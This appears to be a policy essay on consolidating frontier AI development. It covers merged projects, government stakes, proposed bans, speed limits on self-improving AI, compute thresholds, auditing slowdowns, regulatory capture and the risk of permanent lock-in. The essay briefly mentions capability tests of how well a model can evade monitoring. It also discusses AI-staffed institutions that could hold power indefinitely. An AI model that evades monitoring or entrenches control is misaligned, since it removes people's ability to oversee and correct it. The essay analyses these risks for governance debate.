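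Staying outside the project also becomes riskier as companies join, because a government can more easily ban training outside it when fewer companies depend on such training. Companies therefore become easier to persuade over time, and the last may have little choice but to join.

Better terms could reduce the need to threaten companies into joining. Forethought suggests that a single project could limit itself to basic training and safety tests, then let several companies adapt and sell its models. The companies would keep their customers, so they might accept a smaller share of the project.

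A merged project would leave chip suppliers with fewer customers, and a single buyer can push prices down. Suppose three developers each buy 100 chips for a training run, and one project replaces them. If the project's run is three times as large as one of theirs, it buys the same 300 chips. But if the supplier's profit per chip halves, the run must be more than six times as large for the supplier to gain. Forethought's range of three to ten times could therefore leave Nvidia worse or better off. Forethought's plan would also cut off trade with uncooperative countries, so Nvidia would lose customers there. But Forethought suggests that governments could promise to buy chips years ahead, which might be worth more to Nvidia than shares in the project.

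### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, which was still on its website in June 2026, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

OpenAI would decide whether another project shared its values, was careful enough and was ahead. It could easily conclude that no rival qualified, since it is among the leaders itself. Its charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements and doesn't promise a merger.

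In 2018 OpenAI was a small laboratory with little revenue, so it had far less to lose by promising to help a rival. It has since moved towards the leader's column in the table, where the same promise would cost its investors hundreds of billions of dollars.

Altman (2026) doesn't repeat the promise or mention withdrawing it in *Our principles*, published that April. He expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also promises to resist the concentration of power in a few hands, which is in tension with joining a single project.

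When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, they reportedly approached Anthropic's Dario Amodei about merging the two companies, and he declined. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the companies were discussing a much smaller deal, in which each would test the other's commercial models for flaws and keep none of the data. Each would learn more about the safety of the other's models, but they would remain free to race each other.

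### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon helps in judging the risk of exclusion for a company that refuses the government's terms. In early 2026 Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon rejected any such limits and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of defence work. According to a Claw Times summary of an article in The Atlantic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to take the company's technology on the government's terms.

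Anthropic's competitors did not hold back to support it. Murgia writes in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* that OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours and that Google followed. OpenAI said it had negotiated its safeguards independently. Because the government could buy from someone else, it had less reason to take over Anthropic. If the companies merged into a single project, the government would have no second supplier, and if the project refused an order, officials would have to give way or force it to comply.

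The courts have disagreed about the designation. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The same reasoning could apply to any private developer with military customers, so it gives officials an argument for taking control of the models. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

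The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says the dispute publicly raised the question of when a government would decide that a developer was too important to stay private. So far Anthropic has been able to withstand the consequences of refusing. The designation didn't stop it from selling shares to the public in November, which suggests that investors thought complete exclusion was unlikely. By the reasoning in the table, the government would have to make a much stronger threat or offer a very generous share to bring in a company in that position.

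### A public share in the companies

OpenAI has offered the government a small stake without control. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*, cites a Financial Times report that Altman suggested giving the government 5% of the company, worth about $42.6 billion. Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading developers would give up the same share, and a public fund would hold all the stakes. Thubron (2026), in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI as Trump explores AI*, reports that Altman first raised the idea with Trump in 2025. Engadget reports that any deal would need congressional approval.

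In June, Trump spoke of making Americans partners in the AI revolution and called it "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Asked later whether the government would take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might" (CoinGape, *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*). As of July, Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration.

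The government's stake in Intel is the usual model. In August 2025 the government bought 9.9% of the chipmaker for $8.9 billion and took no board seat. Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign before the deal and boasted about the investment afterwards. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 such deals by October 2026 and reports that analysts consider the legal authority for many of them untested.

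Intel's experience suggests why an AI company might give shares to the government. A company that gave away 5% would break even if doing so lowered by about five percentage points the risk of an order that would destroy its value. Because every leading developer would give up the same percentage, OpenAI's offer wouldn't put it behind its rivals or raise their costs more than its own. Kalash adds that a public stake could make companies seem more legitimate to voters who distrust them.

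Thubron reports critics' concern that the government would be both shareholder and regulator. A fund that owned 5% of every leading developer would also gain from higher profits across the industry, so the government would have little reason to want the companies to compete hard. Such a fund would fall well short of a merger, but it would make one easier for the government to accept, since the government would share in any savings as part owner of each company.

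### A ban as the alternative

Companies also have to consider what Congress might do if they refuse every kind of public control. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people, as well as systems that show listed early signs of it. It would also pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill would leave no frontier project for companies to join, so it would hurt a leading company far more than a public stake or a share in an allied partnership would.

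The bill hasn't passed, and Trump, who could veto it, has rejected calls to slow AI development because the US is competing with China. In November Casar named a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress, which Democrats will control. Companies that fear such a ban have reason to offer something milder, as AT&T did when it accepted regulation to avoid public ownership. Amodei's proposed speed limit on self-improving AI would address part of Casar's concern while letting every company keep its own laboratory.

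## Would central control slow AI, and would it protect the leaders?

A speed limit on self-improving AI would slow the technology only if it covered the developers who could otherwise overtake the companies it restricted, if someone could check that those companies obeyed, and if it lasted long enough for safety work to catch up. Its effect on the leading companies' position would depend more on which rivals it held back.

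### Developers outside the regime

Developers outside an American regime are close behind. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated in its *Data Insights* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the cyber abilities that the best closed models had shown six to seven months earlier. Epoch puts the average lag of Chinese models overall at about seven months, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* The article adds about two months to that lag, because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their best models back for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

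Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. That would allow a total slowdown of seven to nine months. ChinaTalk argues that there is more room, because Chinese companies owe part of their progress to American ones. They train on the answers of American models, copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, and buy the same training data months later at a fraction of the price.

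The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, tried to measure this dependence. The top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese companies make up about 6.5 months of that lead by training on American models' answers.

If American companies kept building at full speed but released each model six months later, their Chinese competitors would have to wait six months longer to learn from each one, so the gap might hardly change. The delay could keep dangerous models from the public for a while, but it wouldn't slow the research that worries Amodei most.

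A cut in American computing power would shrink the lead over China. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months of the 13-month lead. If a rule made American companies give up half of their computing power, the lead would fall to about 10 months before any copying. If Chinese companies still won back half of the lead by copying, it would fall to about 5 months. If they still won back 6.5 months, it would fall to about 3. The United States would stay ahead in both cases, but not comfortably.

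This estimate depends on how much Chinese companies copy, and the evidence on that is limited. Anthropic says early signs suggest that its new safeguards have cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99%. If that lasts, the American lead should grow, but an American slowdown would do less to slow China. ChinaTalk doubts that the safeguards will be enough for coding, where a customer must see the actions a model takes even if its reasoning stays hidden.

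An agreement with China would remove the problem, but Beijing has shown little interest in one on Amodei's terms. The state-run Global Times, quoted in the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, accused him of trying to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The two governments have made a smaller start, with White House steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote to his November essay.

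### Which models a rule covers

Most safety laws for frontier AI use a compute threshold. California's SB 53, for example, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer operations than that, including some that set new performance records. A 10²⁶ threshold therefore misses some frontier models from one of the world's leading developers.

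The disclosure also matters for international agreements, most of which would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called it really bad news for such agreements because a secret project would need less hardware than their designers assumed. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models need not include the strongest. He roughly estimated that training Claude Fable 5 may have taken about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that the better methods of 2026 would cut that to about 10²⁶. If so, the threshold would barely cover a new model as good as Fable 5, and one more improvement in methods would bring such a model below the threshold.

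A regulator could keep lowering the threshold. If algorithms become five times as efficient each year, as Ball's figure of 400% implies, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations now will take 2 × 10²⁵ in a year and 4 × 10²⁴ in two. The threshold would have to fall by 80% a year to keep covering it. Each cut would bring in smaller developers, for whom the fixed costs of testing would be a heavier burden, so lowering the threshold would also protect the leaders.

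OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, another form of perplexity, measured after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't capture the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on loss alone might also push developers to use more reinforcement learning, which could make models less safe. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that companies' scores are hard to compare because they train on different data and divide text into units differently.

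Kaplan would instead combine tests of what a finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much of the next system is built by AI alone. Companies would find this combination harder to game than a single number, but it would need more judgement, which gives more influence to whoever runs the tests.

### Checking that companies slow down

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of a company's computing power used to make AI more capable. In their example, the share falls from 66% to 20%, and the company uses much of the rest to serve customers. The company would log every job on its chips and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that this basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that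 means 6% of all computing power, a company that reported 20% could be using 26%, which would still be a large cut from 66%.

The company and its auditor would also have to agree on what counts as making AI more capable. Safety work can improve a product, and product work can improve the next model. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) point out that the simplest solution is to count everything an AI company does, but they prefer to leave out some safety and product work so that companies can use their spare computing power for it. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI.

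Voluntary slowdowns are harder still to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date of the training run it postponed, and that Anthropic itself decides which research its 14-day wait allows. The article accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned one of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The METR staff inside the company are better placed than its investors to check the dates.

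### How long a slowdown could last

Politicians may abandon a rule that slows AI even if companies obey it. Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would make them comfortable with slowing down, and none had a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she argues that no lead would be enough, because people who fear losing keep finding new signs that China is catching up. She thinks many of these signs have little to do with frontier AI.

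Rules that burden newcomers face less pressure of this kind. Few politicians would blame a testing requirement for losing a race with China if it only kept a small American start-up out of the market. Such rules can last, as they did when the Civil Aeronautics Board kept new trunk airlines out for four decades. A regime that began with both a speed limit and costly certification could therefore lose the speed limit within a few years but keep the certification, which would protect the leaders without slowing them.

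### Who gains when everyone slows down

Suppose a leading developer is six months ahead of its closest follower, and each gains one unit of capability a month. If a rule slows only the leader to half speed, the follower closes the gap by half a unit a month and catches up in 12 months. If the rule slows both to half speed, the gap stays at six units, but the follower now takes 12 months to cover it, so the leader's lead doubles from six months to 12.

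| Companies at half speed | Gap after 12 months | Time the follower needs to cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 units | 6 months |
| Leader only | None | None |
| Both | 6 units | 12 months |
| Follower only | 12 units | 24 months |

A large fixed cost or a long wait for approval could produce the result in the last row if it delayed the follower's research but not the leader's. In the third row, the leader is protected only while the rule is in force. When the rule expires, the follower returns to full speed and is six months behind again.

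A leader doesn't earn twice as much when its lead in time doubles, because its best model is still six units better than the follower's. But it may save money. Suppose each unit costs 10 to develop and brings in 2 a month while only the leader can sell it. At full speed, the leader develops one unit a month and has six on sale that the follower can't match, so it earns 12 a month, spends 10 and makes a profit of 2. At half speed, it still earns 12 but spends only 5, so its profit is 7. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* similarly argues that a joint slowdown would let companies that lose money spend less "without having to fear being overtaken by hungrier competitors".

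Real companies would save less than this, because they can't get back what they have already spent on data centres and might gain fewer new customers if progress slowed. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning its delay became news, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

A leading company's request that a rule also bind its closest followers is weak evidence of its motive. A leader that wanted protection would insist on this, since a rule that bound only the leader would let its followers catch up. Amodei has written that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Claude Mythos from February to June 2026. But a leader that cared only about safety would also want its followers bound, because a slowdown that others ignore achieves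 little.

The kind of limit a company proposes is slightly better evidence of whether it wants protection. If a rule sets a ceiling three units above the leader's present level instead of a speed limit, the leader reaches it in three months and has to stop. The follower arrives six months later, and the lead is gone. A leader that wants protection should therefore prefer a common speed limit, and a company in second place should prefer a ceiling. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is a speed limit, and OpenAI's proposal is a ceiling that rises as safety improves. But Amodei also wants officials to be able to stop a model that reaches a given level without matching safeguards, which works like a ceiling, so his plan is not what a leader would write purely to protect itself.

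### Design features that entrench or open

| Feature | Effect on the leaders' position | Effect on the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs of testing | Strengthens it | Little, since leaders can pay |
| Board of experts from member companies | Strengthens it | Members could agree on a slower pace or block one |
| Queue for approval | Strengthens it | Delays releases but not research |
| Relief from liability | Strengthens it | Gives companies less reason for caution |
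| Exemption for small developers | Weakens it | Leaks if they get close to the frontier |
| Public funding | Depends on who gets inspected first | Pays for more inspectors |
| Seats for open-weight developers | Weakens it a little | May make a slower pace harder to agree |
| Expiry date | Weakens it | Ends the slowdown unless Congress renews it |

Waiting for a test can hurt developers more than its cost. If an office can review 10 models a year and developers submit 15, the backlog grows by six months of work every year. As with a shortage of assessors, newcomers would suffer most, and by the time a newcomer's model was reviewed, cheaper rivals might have caught up with it.

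Relief from liability can favor the leaders, which is easy to overlook because it appears to benefit everyone who complies. Suppose that each year a developer has a 1% chance of causing damage of 5,000. A leader with assets of 10,000 would pay 50 a year on average. A start-up with assets of 200 would go bankrupt after paying 200, so its average cost is 2 a year. If a law offers immunity to any company that passes a yearly audit costing 10, the leader gains 40 a year and the start-up loses 8. Amodei's decision to leave companies open to lawsuits therefore gives up immunity that would be worth far more to Anthropic than to a small rival.

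The American Conservative cites a Depression-era precedent for boards drawn from members. In the early 1930s Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed that trade associations of companies with at least 50 employees coordinate their industries. Much of his plan went into the National Recovery Administration of 1933, under which industries wrote their own codes of competition. A review board led by the lawyer Clarence Darrow reported in 1934 that large companies dominated many of the codes, and the Supreme Court struck down the system in 1935. The codes fixed prices and output. No AI company has asked for that, but a board that could set the pace of development would have some control over output.

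Measures that open the market also have drawbacks. An exemption for small developers can leave dangerous models unchecked, and public funding can still favour the leaders, as it did in meat inspection. A seat on the board gives open-weight developers early warning of new rules and a chance to object, but they may still lose every vote.

An expiry date may be the most useful, because supporters of a regime would have to win over both houses of Congress and the president again to keep it. Under an ordinary law, critics have to win over all three to end it, so deadlock preserves the regime. Expiry dates don't always end a law. Congress let a ban on assault weapons lapse in 2004, but it renewed Section 702, a surveillance law passed in 2008, in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Incumbents that profit from a regime would lobby hard at each renewal.

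### What a slower transition could buy

Supporters of a slowdown think these side effects are worth accepting for an extra year or two of safety research on today's models. Amodei adds that society must have a say in how people use the technology, and that public debate takes time.

He also describes the harm that delay could do. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If those cures would save ten million lives a year, a two-year delay would lead to 20 million deaths. The delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people alive by more than a quarter of a percentage point.

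That is a low bar for anyone who takes the danger seriously, but meeting it depends on assumptions that critics reject. Researchers would have to use the time well, and what they learn from current models would have to apply to stronger ones. Developers outside the regime would have to be too far behind to cause the same catastrophe. Extra time would also not be enough to secure public consent, because a standards body run by three companies could give the public two more years without asking what it wants.

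The calculation also assumes that the slowdown ends when the safety work is done.

### The fear of permanent stagnation

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that strong global governance could make a civilisation stagnate. When countries make their own rules, a country that bans a useful technology falls behind others, and its citizens notice. Hanson thinks this correction already works badly because regulators around the world tend to copy each other, for example in their caution about nuclear power. A single global authority would remove the correction entirely. He also observes that large organisations and legal codes tend to decay as they age and that new ones normally replace them, but a world government would have no competitor to replace it.

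The economic historian Joel Mokyr gives some historical support for this in his work on Cardwell's law, the observation that no nation stays technologically creative for long. Mokyr argues that people with a stake in existing methods eventually gain enough power to block new ones. Europe kept advancing because its many states competed, so when one country slowed, another took the lead. Columbus, for example, could take his plan to Spain after Portugal turned it down. The economist Bryan Caplan similarly argues that dictatorships find it harder to survive when their people can see richer and freer countries nearby.

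These arguments assume that one country's experiment mainly affects that country. This is roughly true of telephones and airlines, but supporters of a global AI regime say AI is different because one reckless developer could harm everyone, and competition between countries can't correct a mistake that nobody survives. Hanson's side can answer that regulators said the same about earlier technologies and were usually wrong, and that nobody can know which dangers are real if every country forbids the experiment.

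Past regimes also ended, as trucks, nicotine pouches, antitrust suits and elections each broke an incumbent's hold. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could remove most of the reasons institutions decay. Leaders die and their successors want different things, but an AI system that carries out an institution's goals need not age, and the institution could store those goals exactly. Soldiers and officials sometimes refuse orders, but an institution could staff itself with copies of an AI it had tested for loyalty.

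Digital storage can make errors extremely rare. Suppose an institution keeps five copies of its founding goals, each copy has a 1% chance of corruption in any year, and every year the institution restores all five to the majority version. It loses the original only if at least three copies fail in the same year, a chance of about one in 100,000. With 11 copies, the chance is about one in two billion. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

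They are describing what would be possible, not predicting it. Their argument depends on AI that can do everything people can and reliably does what its makers intend. The institution would also need enough economic and military power to defeat every challenger, which they think it could have if most of the world's powers agreed to set it up. It could preserve something good, such as a constitution that protects freedom of speech, as well as something bad.

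If the safety research that a slowdown would allow shows how to make AI faithfully pursue the goals its makers choose, it will reduce the danger that people lose control of AI, but it will also supply what a permanent regime would need. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument is therefore more worrying for people who expect alignment to succeed than for people who expect it to fail.

A 60 to 90 day wait for a few American companies falls far short of such an institution. A global ban on frontier training outside one project, enforced by control of the world's chips, would be closer. It would also slow AI much more, because no outside developer could catch up. But outside developers would also have provided the main evidence of what people were losing because of the ban. An expiry date might not help, because the project's members would control the most powerful AI when they were due to give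 it up.
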